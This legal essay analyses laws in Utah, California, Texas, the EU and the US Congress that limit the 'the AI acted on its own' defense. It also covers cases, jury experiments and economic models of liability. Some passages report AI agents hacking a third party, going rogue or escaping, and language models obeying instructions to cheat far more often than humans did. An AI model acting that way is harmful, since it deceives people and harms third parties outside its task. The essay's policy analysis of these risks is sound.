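Utah, California and the European Union have each passed a law that bars some of the arguments a defendant can make when its automated system causes harm. The two American statutes bar little more than the claim that the system was a separate actor, which has seldom won a case. The European law goes much further when people are injured or their property is damaged, because the maker of a defective AI system can owe compensation even if the maker was careful.

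### Utah's consumer protection rule

Utah's rule took effect first, on May 1, 2024. It covers the laws that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, such as those against deceptive selling. Under Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a business that breaks one of these laws cannot defend itself on the grounds that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or "was used in furtherance of the violation".

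The Utah Legislature (2025) re-enacted the rule as section 13-75-102, the number that many sources still give, and it is now section 13-77-102. Its three phrases are unchanged, but the definition of generative AI is narrower. The 2024 text covered systems that interact with a person through text, audio or images and produce unscripted output. Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers only systems designed "to simulate human conversation with a consumer". A shop's chatbot still fits that definition, but an AI agent that wrongly charges a customer's card without any conversation probably doesn't. The shop could then try blaming the agent, though a judge could reject that defense without a statute, as the judges did in *Swarens* and *Bockhorst*.

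If a Salt Lake City furniture store's chatbot invents a refund policy, the store cannot defend itself by saying that the chatbot made the promise. Having told customers that they were talking to a machine would not help much either. The same chapter of the code requires businesses to disclose the use of a machine to a customer who asks, and it protects a business from penalties under that requirement if its chatbot makes the disclosure clearly throughout the conversation. That protection does not cover the false promise.

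The store may still be able to argue that no employee knew about the promise. Utah's main consumer protection statute defines many deceptive practices as acts a business commits knowingly or intentionally, and the rule on generative AI does not settle whose knowledge counts when a chatbot makes the statement. A judge could treat the chatbot's words as the store's own and still require evidence that someone at the store knew they were false. The state could prove that knowledge much more easily after the first customer complained.

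### California's section 1714.46

California's AB 316, introduced by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to civil claims of every kind. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of its sponsors, did not want to leave the question of responsibility to decades of litigation. It told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner store.

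Subdivision (a) of the California Civil Code section defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in autonomy and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". This covers chatbots, driving systems and AI agents, so the statute bars the defense for them. It probably doesn't cover a program that only follows rules its programmers wrote, like Ford's billing computer, so courts would still decide whether to allow the defense for such programs.

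Subdivision (b) applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which includes the developer, the deployer, and a firm that adapts someone else's model. It may not cover every lawsuit, because it refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". For example, a nonprofit suing OpenAI over a break-in at another company may have to explain how the break-in harmed the nonprofit itself.

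Under subdivision (b), it "shall not be a defense" that the AI autonomously caused the harm, and the defendant "may not assert" that it did. The first part changes little, since no California court is known to have accepted such a defense. The second part may matter more, because it gives the claimant's lawyer a reason to object when the defendant tells the jury that the machine was to blame. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that blaming the machine could reduce what a deployer pays.

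Subdivision (c) still lets the defendant present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and other evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The drafting is untidy because disputing causation or foreseeability is normally a denial, not an affirmative defense. A judge is unlikely to accept an argument that the subdivision therefore protects only affirmative defenses, since it mentions this evidence by name.

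Its history supports the broader reading. The version the Assembly passed in May 2025 contained no such list. TechNet, an industry group, complained that it would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risk imposing strict liability. The committee's staff replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. But they also quoted an analysis in which the Assembly's judiciary committee predicted that defendants would argue that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose".

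The analysis for California's Senate Judiciary Committee took a narrower view in June, under which claimants would still have to prove every element and defendants could still present evidence in reply. On September 2 the Senate amended the bill, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses described the change as clarifying which defenses and evidence remained available. Subdivision (c) names the subjects that TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had asked about. The Assembly accepted the amendments a week later, 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). A claimant who now quotes the earlier analysis to keep out evidence of foreseeability should lose.

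Legislative staff also warned that removing the defense might encourage more lawsuits, at a cost to the courts of about $10,500 for each eight-hour day. That warning is hard to reconcile with the committee's view that the defense was only theoretical, since barring a defense nobody had used should not lead to many new lawsuits.

No court appears to have applied the section by early December 2026.

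### What the owner of a delivery robot can still argue

Suppose a grocery store in Sacramento buys a sidewalk delivery robot that uses AI to choose its path. The robot swerves around a dog, hits a woman and breaks her hip. She sues the store for negligence. Section 1714.46 affects which defenses the store may raise.

| The store's sentence | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot decided to swerve, so the robot caused this and we did not." | No | This is the barred claim |
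| "We inspected it every morning and kept to the maker's speed limit." | Yes | It denies carelessness |
| "No reasonable store would have expected it to swerve like that." | Yes | It concerns foreseeability |
| "She had already tripped on the curb when the robot reached her." | Yes | It concerns causation |
| "The manufacturer sent out a faulty update the night before." | Yes | It concerns another firm's fault |
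| "She stepped in front of it while looking at her phone." | Yes | It concerns the victim's own fault |

A court would have difficulty if the store argued, "The robot taught itself to swerve, and nobody could have predicted it." The first half resembles the barred claim that the robot acted on its own, but the second half is an argument about foreseeability. A judge could hardly let the store argue foreseeability without letting it explain how the robot learned. The judge would probably admit the evidence and instruct the jury that the robot's independence is not itself a reason to find for the store, though jurors may not keep the two ideas apart. A well-advised store would talk about its inspections and the limits of what anyone could have known, and would avoid the word "autonomous".

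Blaming the manufacturer could also save the store money. In California, each defendant at fault can be made to pay all of a victim's financial losses, but only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering. Say the woman has $100,000 in medical bills and $200,000 in pain and suffering, and the jury finds the store 30% at fault and the manufacturer 70%. She can collect up to $160,000 from the store, which is all of the medical bills plus 30% of the rest. Each further percentage point of fault shifted to the manufacturer saves the store $2,000, an incentive that Section 1714.46 leaves in place.

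### States that deny personhood, and Texas

Some states have barred the separate-actor claim in another way, by passing laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws were not mainly about lawsuits over software. Idaho's also denies personhood to animals and "environmental elements", in response to campaigns to give legal rights to rivers and other parts of nature.

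Laws that say AI is not a person rule out the argument that a chatbot is, in the words of the tribunal in *Moffatt*, a separate legal entity. They don't make anyone else responsible. They may even make it harder for claimants to hold a firm liable as the AI's employer, since the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasoned that a firm can be vicariously liable only for a wrong that another person committed. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address this by also making the owner or user responsible for harm that an AI system causes.

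Texas took nearly the opposite approach from California. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on the same day as section 1714.46, January 1, 2026. It prohibits several uses of AI, but mostly only where the developer or deployer intended the result. For example, a company may not develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, but evidence that the system disadvantages such a group does not by itself prove that intent.

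The no-knowledge claim is therefore a complete defense to many accusations under the Texas act. If the state accused a vendor of selling hiring software that screened out older applicants, the vendor could reply that nobody there intended this and that the software had learned it from past hiring data. The act also protects a defendant when somebody else used its system in a prohibited way, which is a form of the someone-else claim. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation.

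The intent requirement reasonably spares a small firm from penalties for a bias it did not know about. It doesn't replace other laws, so a Texan injured by a delivery robot can still sue for negligence. But an intent rule leaves a firm that finds bias in its software and doesn't fix it worse off than one that never tested. The act partly makes up for this by protecting companies that discover violations through their own testing.

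### The European Union's product liability directive

The EU has changed the test for liability instead of listing forbidden excuses. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to bring their national laws into line with it. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive alone.

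The new law originally covered products marketed "after 9 December 2026". The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the same date. The old law continued to cover products marketed before December 9, so neither law covered products first marketed on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December", so the new law applies to products marketed from December 9 onward.

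Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive defines "product" to include software. Its preamble explains that this applies whether the software runs on the buyer's device or as an online service, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover information as such, or free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, classified Liang's chatbot as a service.

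#### Learned behavior

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, a judge must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it goes on sale. The preamble states more directly that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This is the clearest official rejection of the unforeseeable-malfunction claim, although a preamble is not itself a rule and only guides judges in interpreting the articles.

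The maker of the delivery robot also cannot easily argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. Manufacturers normally escape liability if they prove that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software, or a missing safety update, that is still within their control. The preamble includes machine-learning algorithms among such software. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, which for a connected robot may be its whole working life.

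#### Evidence

Under ordinary rules, a firm can benefit when nobody knows why its system failed. The directive makes that much less useful. Once the injured person has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it has. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer does not disclose the relevant evidence;
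- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, but it will need evidence about its own system, which it may be unable to produce if it kept no useful records.

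#### What the manufacturer can still argue

The most important remaining defense is development risk. A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. A company may control its software for years, so it also has to keep up with new research.

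The result may depend on how broadly a judge describes the defect, much as foreseeability does in negligence. Perhaps no test could have revealed that the robot would learn to swerve around dogs into pedestrians, but any competent engineer could have discovered a defect described as the lack of a reliable way to stop near people. The second description fits the preamble's statement on unexpected behavior better. Member states may also exclude the defense. Finland and Luxembourg rejected it under the old law and may keep doing so if they notify the European Commission. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to particular products and justify it.

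Under the directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, although the victim's own carelessness can. In Benavides, the driver's fault relieved Tesla of most of the compensatory damages. Under the directive, if the car was defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation and then had to recover what it could from the driver. The preamble treats a machine operator's lapse of concentration as a foreseeable use, which would have weakened Tesla's argument that the driver alone was responsible. Warnings also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

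Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and damage to data that they do not use for work at all. Moffatt's overpaid fare, Mobley's rejected applications and a company's cost of recovering from a cyberattack would not qualify.

It also leaves out most deployers. The grocery store is not a manufacturer unless it substantially modified the robot or built one itself. A woman injured because the store ignored warnings would have to sue the store under national law and usually prove carelessness. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let judges order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI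 system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### The bills in Congress

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, although experts warn that existing American law may not cover rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects disputes over who pays. The policy depends on the claims people can bring, and the federal hacking statute requires intent.

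By October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to close part of that gap. It would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Under Hawley's plan, AI companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The article adds that the bill would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

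Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer could still argue that nobody there recognized the danger, though it could no longer win by showing that nobody chose the target. That argument would be less believable after repeated escapes. The criminal provision, at least as Hawley described it, also fits a thief who sends an AI agent to rob a bank better than a developer whose test went wrong.

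Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at a hearing on September 30 were more worried about falling behind China. Rick Scott said that the United States had to stay competitive, and Joni Ernst said that it must continue to innovate. This argument against costly rules in general has less force against liability limited to recklessness, which a developer can avoid by acting on the risks it knows about. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the hacking laws. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

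The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a White House commitment that made each company responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding". The commitment creates no right to sue, but it describes layers of controls and audits that companies should have. A claimant in a negligence case could cite it as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable.

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the remedy as damages. Third parties are people who never dealt with the developer, such as the owner of a website that an agent attacks. They are often the hardest to compensate now because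 they have no contract with the developer.

The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill by Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, is closer to the European approach. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026.

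## Which liability rules leave nothing to gain by claiming autonomy

Courts have mostly rejected the defense that the automated system did it when liability depended on a duty, control over the system, or whose instrument the system was. The defense has sometimes worked when liability depended on a person's intent, a person's decision, or the defendant's own act.

| Case | Version argued | Legal test | Result |
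|---|---|---|---|
| Swarens, 1969 | No-knowledge: a computer error | Wrongful taking of property | Failed |
| Packin, 1969 | No-act: cruise control was driving | Speeding, without proof of intent | Failed |
| Baker, 1977 | Unforeseeable malfunction: cruise control stuck | Speeding, without proof of intent | Failed |
| Kane, 2015 | No-knowledge: nobody had yet identified the debts | Notice and a duty to repay | Failed at a preliminary stage |
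| Moffatt, 2024 | Separate-actor, in the tribunal's paraphrase | Reasonable care | Failed |
| Mobley, 2024 | Someone-else: customers decide | Whether the vendor was the employers' legal agent | Failed so far |
| Benavides, 2025 | Someone-else: the driver | Defective design and its part in the crash | Failed in part; the driver's share reduced the compensation |
| GEMA, 2025 | Someone-else: users | Who was responsible for the copies | Failed, subject to appeal |
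| Hamm and Munich, 2026 | No-act: the answers were automatic | Whether the statement was the company's own | Failed, in Munich on most points |
| American Council of Learned Societies, 2026 | Separate-actor, in the judge's summary | Whether officials adopted the program's answers | Failed; on appeal |
| Bockhorst, 1972 | No-knowledge | Knowledge and intent | Failed |
| Coscia, 2017 | No-knowledge: no proof of intent for each order | Intent to cancel orders | Failed |
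| Pintarich, 2018 | No-act: the official had decided nothing | A mental process of deciding | Worked |
| Quoine, 2020 | No-knowledge | What the programmer knew or should have known | Worked |
| Cendyn, 2025 | No-act: the hotels made no agreement | An agreement restraining trade | Worked |
| Netcom, 1995, and Cablevision, 2008 | No-act | Whose act made the copy | Worked |
| Metropolitan International Schools, 2009 | No-act | Whether Google published the words | Worked |
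| Amazon v. Perplexity, 2026 | No-act: the user entered the site | Who accessed the computer | Worked at a preliminary stage |
| Walters and Hangzhou, both 2025 | Unforeseeable malfunction: care taken, errors unavoidable | Fault | Worked |

Several rows don't fit the pattern neatly. State Farm and Coscia both lost under tests of intent because there was good evidence of what people at the firm had known or designed. The developers in the last row won under a test of fault, but they did so by showing the precautions they had taken, not by arguing that the software acted independently. The cases are also not a random sample, since Knight Capital and many other defendants settled. Still, defendants have stood to gain from claiming autonomy mainly when liability required a mental state or an act that only a person could supply.

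### What people do when a machine can take the blame

A rule that makes liability depend on human intention gives people a reason to keep their instructions vague, and experiments suggest that many would do so. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, several of which used a die-rolling game. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by overstating the rolls. In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it.

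Of those who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. The others had to have a program report for them. Some wrote its rules, stating what it should report for each possible roll, and about 75% of them asked for honest reports. The figure was about 50% among those who instead chose example data for the program to learn from. Others set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. Results were nearly the same in a second study of 801 people, among the roughly half who chose to delegate when they didn't have to.

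Part of the drop may come from how the researchers measured honesty, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the main results also held when they compared the numbers reported. Someone who turned the dial toward profit could truthfully say that he had never told the program to misreport a roll. A firm would say the same if its trading agent learned to manipulate prices.

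In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model. In the die game, they did not ask the model for significantly more cheating than they asked of the person. In a game about declaring income for tax, they intended models to declare slightly less of the income (82.9%) than people (85%). The difference in obedience was much larger. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%, depending on the game.

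The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Participants stood to gain only cents and nobody faced a lawsuit, so the experiments measure temptation rather than how companies respond to liability. They suggest an easily overlooked drawback of replacing staff with machines. A clerk who refuses or reports a dishonest instruction gives the firm knowledge and gives a court a witness, as Robert Kane and Coscia's programmer did. However, Köbis and colleagues point out that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence.

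Jurors may also be lenient toward a machine that shares control with a person. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, and it mattered little whether it was a person or a machine. If both failed to act, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

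*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the study, gives blame scores out of 100 for a car that works like Tesla's Autopilot, with the machine driving and a person watching. The person scored 73 and the machine 57. When a second machine did the watching, the driving machine scored 68 for the same failure.

The researchers worried that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly, but their best sample gives less reason for this worry than the others. Blame for the person exceeded blame for the machine by about 17 points among 786 online participants, but by less than 3 points among 2,000 people who were chosen to represent the US population and who read realistic news reports. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, conclude that makers of autonomous vehicles are right to worry about what juries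 will do. The two views are compatible because Marchant and Bazzi were writing about vehicles that need no human driver, so there may be nobody in the car to share the blame. A manufacturer gains by blaming the person beside the machine, and would lose that advantage by saying that the machine acted alone.

Customers' reactions give a firm another reason to blame software, whatever the liability rule. In one of the eight experiments in *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021), 251 people read about a recall of Fiat Chrysler cars with faulty cruise control. Those told that an algorithm had made the mistake rated the brand 4.59 on average, compared with 4.17 among those told that employees had. Participants thought an algorithm was less capable of intending anything, and so less responsible.

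The advantage disappeared when the software seemed more like a person. In a study about an investment firm that had lost its customers' money, the firm's rating was 4.25 when an algorithm was at fault and 3.63 when a manager was. When the algorithm was named Charles, the rating was 3.74, about the same as for the manager. In a study about offensive posts on Twitter, the company's rating was 4.76 when an ordinary algorithm was at fault, 4.20 when employees were and 4.21 when an algorithm that learned from data was. These were short online surveys about a brand, not court verdicts, and some of the differences were small. But the results suggest that if a company's chatbot has a name and a personality, claiming that it is a separate actor is poor public relations.

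### Agency laundering

Some people use a system partly so that they can blame it. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, gives the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it herself but would rather avoid her colleagues' anger, so she appoints a committee whose members she knows want the same thing. When colleagues complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

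The three philosophers call this agency laundering. Someone launders her agency when she is morally responsible for a matter, gives another person or process a causal part in it, and hides her own part by presenting that person or process as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability. As a result, she fails to account properly for what happened. A computer program can take the committee's place. Agency laundering differs from Matthias's "responsibility gap", in which there may be nobody who is responsible.

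Fox's use of ChatGPT to review humanities grants comes close to laundering a decision. He set the criterion, and the government's lawyers later treated the program's answers as an explanation of why each grant was objectionable. Knight Capital's malfunctioning router is not an example, since nobody used it to hide a decision. Laundering works best when a court looks for whoever made the decision, as the Australian judges did in *Pintarich*. It does little against a duty, since the chair remains responsible for the curriculum whoever votes on it, just as Michigan's unemployment agency remained responsible for its fraud findings.

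### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to direct deliveries of chemicals, and a serious mistake would do $1,000,000 of damage to a neighbor's property. Without supervision, the chance of one is 6% a year. A trained supervisor costs $40,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. The expected annual damage falls from $60,000 to $10,000, so supervision is worth paying for.

If the neighbor has to prove that someone at the company knew of the mistake, a company that leaves its AI unsupervised pays nothing, because nobody was watching. A supervisor would cost $40,000 and might notice a problem, which would give the company the knowledge that the neighbor has to prove. Under this rule, the argument that the AI acted alone can be worth $1,000,000 to the company each time.

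Under negligence, a court should find a company careless if it goes without a supervisor who costs less than the harm she would prevent. A company that employs her is careful and pays only her salary, while a company without her expects to pay $60,000 multiplied by the chance that the court detects the lack of supervision. Supervising is cheaper only if that chance is more than two in three. This assumes that the neighbor can show that a supervisor would probably have prevented the accident, which is plausible because she would prevent five in six. If courts could identify the one accident in six that she would not have prevented, and excuse the company for it, the chance of detection would have to exceed four in five for supervising to be cheaper.

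Under strict liability the company pays for every accident, so it supervises, because supervising costs $50,000 in all and not supervising costs $60,000. But if the company has only $500,000, it can't lose more than that. Going without a supervisor then costs 6% of $500,000, or $30,000, while supervising costs $45,000. Supervision is worthwhile only for a company able to pay at least $800,000.

| Rule | Expected cost without supervision | Expected cost with supervision | Does the company supervise? |
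|---|---|---|---|
| Liability requires human knowledge | $0 | $40,000 or more | No |
| Negligence, failure always detected | $60,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, failure detected half the time | $30,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Strict liability | $60,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, company has $500,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | No |

Strict liability also encourages supervision only if enough victims collect. If only 70% did, a company would expect to pay $42,000 without supervision and $47,000 with it, so it would not supervise. At the same rate, a negligence rule would still make supervision slightly cheaper, because a careful company is not liable. In practice, strict liability has the advantage that victims have less to prove and should therefore collect more often, especially when nobody can reconstruct what happened inside an AI system.

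### Strict liability

A company that can pay damages has nothing to gain under strict liability by saying its AI acted on its own. Strict liability also affects how much of an activity people undertake. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of taxi drivers who all drive carefully. Under negligence, they do not pay for the accidents that still happen, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Strict liability would raise fares to cover these accidents.

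The same applies to the chemical company, whose AI agents each still do $10,000 of expected damage a year under good supervision. If one more agent would add $6,000 to profits after the supervisor's salary, the company will use it under negligence, even though the neighbors will lose more than the company gains. Under strict liability, the company will do without it. Courts hearing negligence cases rarely ask whether a careful defendant should have used an AI system at all. For example, Walters argued unsuccessfully that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT.

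The best objection to strict liability is that a company can produce benefits it isn't paid for. Driver assistance might save lives, but its maker would pay for the deaths it caused and receive nothing for most of the deaths it prevented. Buyers do pay for safety, which rewards the maker for some of the benefit, and a safer system would have fewer accidents to pay for. The objection still holds where a human competitor pays only for carelessness and the AI system's owner pays for all harm, because the difference in liability costs could favor a more dangerous human driver.

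Victims' behavior matters too, because pedestrians who know they will be compensated have less reason to avoid busy roads. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done gives both sides the right incentives about how much of an activity to engage in. Drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the whole loss to drive or walk the right distance. Strict liability is therefore a better choice when the injurer's activity matters more than the victim's, as it does when the victim is an outsider like Hugging Face, which could hardly have avoided OpenAI's agents.

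Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* models a world in which every car is autonomous and finds that strict liability for manufacturers would leave accident risks about where they would be with no liability. Suppose two such cars collide. Each buyer has paid, through the price of his car, for the harm to the other person, and he collects for the harm to himself, so on balance he bears only his own loss, as he would without liability. Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead of to the victims. The same problem could arise when two firms' AI agents harm each other, but not where the victims run no such system.

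American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, which excludes almost anything that millions of people do. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. That requirement would be odd for AI, because strict liability would stop applying to a dangerous kind of agent once it became common.

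In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes treating the development of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. He would also have courts add punitive damages to ordinary cases to account for disasters that no developer could pay for. Suppose that one kind of failure causes a $100 billion catastrophe for every 10,000 ordinary accidents, and that the developer could pay at most $10 billion. Spreading the remaining $90 billion over the 10,000 accidents would add $9 million to each award, so the developer would face the whole risk before the catastrophe occurred.

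But nobody can estimate such a probability with much confidence, and American courts normally require proof of malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages. A jury hearing a case about one modest accident would have to base damages on a disaster that has never happened. Legislators could set the amounts by formula, which would make them more predictable but no less speculative.

### Vicarious liability and objective standards

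Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that courts should treat some algorithms as employees. A corporation would be liable for an algorithm's wrongs if the corporation has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The chemical company would meet both conditions, so blaming its agent would only help the neighbor's case.

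The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce objected that an AI system cannot itself do a legal wrong. A judge could answer by asking whether the conduct would have been wrongful if a person in the same job had done it. This test works for a delivery or a diagnosis, but it is harder to apply to a system that does something no person could, such as watching a million accounts at once, because there is no ordinary employee to compare it with.

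The exception for employees who go off on their own business could undo much of the benefit if courts applied it to AI agents. A court could avoid this by extending liability to any conduct the assignment made possible, but the rule would be close to strict liability.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that rules that require intention might shield the use of AI programs from liability. They want the law to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires knowledge or recklessness from a human defendant, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. Any stricter standard that already applies to people would stay. A company that replaced a financial adviser with an AI program would still owe its clients the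 highest standard of care, because nobody should be able to reduce a duty by replacing a person with a machine.

The two Yale professors explain that American law sometimes requires a guilty state of mind to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about online threats, the Supreme Court worried that a looser test would frighten people out of lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

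That reasoning is convincing for the program but less so for the developer. A company that had to pay for every careless falsehood about a politician might block most questions about politicians, and its users would lose true answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law already lets a public figure recover for a knowing lie, even if listeners wanted to hear it. That reply is incomplete because the actual-malice rule exists partly to protect listeners from losing true statements. The proposal is easier to defend for hacking or price manipulation, where the public would lose little if some of the conduct were suppressed.

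The presumption would have the most effect in a case like the Hugging Face breach. The claimant would have to show that OpenAI had tested its agents unreasonably, but not that anyone there knew about the attack. In the worked example, the company would move from the first row of the table to the negligence rows, where a developer can still argue that the accident was unforeseeable and may avoid liability if the claimant can't prove otherwise. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a more flexible version, in which judges weigh several factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular rule. That would suit criminal law better than one presumption for everything, but companies would find the outcome harder to predict.

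### Duties to control, reversed burdens and statutory bars

Under a duty to control, such as the market access rule that Knight Capital broke, a company is at fault for lacking the required safeguard, whatever its agent did. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law, since agents can increasingly do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Ayres and Balkin apply a similar idea to copyright, proposing that an AI company could claim fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying, only if it had taken reasonable steps such as filtering out near-copies of its training material.

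Companies may satisfy the duty only on paper. In the tests by Köbis and colleagues, a general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to stop three of the four models from cheating in the die game. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. A regulator that asked only whether a developer had told its model to be honest would have approved the weaker measure. The regulator could instead require tests of how often an agent breaks a specific rule, and judge the developer by the results. Such tests are practical for known dangers but would miss those nobody has thought to test for.

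Reversing the burden of proof addresses cases where the company knows more than its victim. The EU's product liability directive partly does this through its presumptions. In the United States, Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act in December 2023. The bill, which did not become law, would have removed the state-of-mind requirement for securities violations involving AI unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

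In the worked example, a company that had to prove its own care would lose nearly every case if it had no supervisor, so its expected cost would rise toward $60,000, whatever the neighbor could find out. But a careful company would also need records to prove its care. If they cost $15,000 a year, supervising would cost $55,000 and still be cheaper. If they cost more than $20,000, the company would do better to dismiss the supervisor and pay for the accidents. This is the main objection to the rule, and it is serious for small firms. The law could answer it by specifying a short list of records, such as the agent's instructions, its actions and any alarms, that would be enough to prove care unless the claimant showed otherwise. An AI system can store much of this automatically.

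Statutory bars such as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code do the least to reduce what a company gains by claiming autonomy, because the company can still argue that nobody knew what the system was doing. The argument for a bar depends on how jurors respond when a company blames the machine, and the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues supports that argument.

In experiments by Srinivasan and Abi, the firms that benefited from blaming software had ordinary algorithms, not ones that learned. The California statute probably leaves out programs that only follow fixed rules, so it may apply least where blaming a computer wins the most sympathy.

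### Compulsory insurance

None of these rules has much effect on a company that cannot pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names this as a weakness of lawsuits compared with safety regulation, along with the chance that the injurer is never sued. Compulsory insurance addresses the inability to pay. If the law made the company with $500,000 insure the full $1,000,000, and premiums equaled the expected loss, the company would pay $60,000 a year without a supervisor and $10,000 with one. It would then hire the supervisor, because the supervisor and the lower premium together would cost $50,000.

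Premiums reward supervision only if the insurer can check for it. If every customer paid the same premium, the company would save $40,000 by dismissing the supervisor. Insurers have little claims history for AI agents, so at first they may have to charge similar firms similar amounts or refuse to cover the largest losses. They could ask for the records and test results that a duty to control would generate, which is a good reason to combine insurance with that duty. Insurance can also get the victim paid sooner. Under Britain's self-driving car law, the insurer pays the victim first and then argues over fault with the manufacturer.

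Insurance cannot replace a liability rule. If the neighbor had to prove that a person knew of the mistake, claims would be rare, so premiums would be close to zero and the policy would hardly ever pay.

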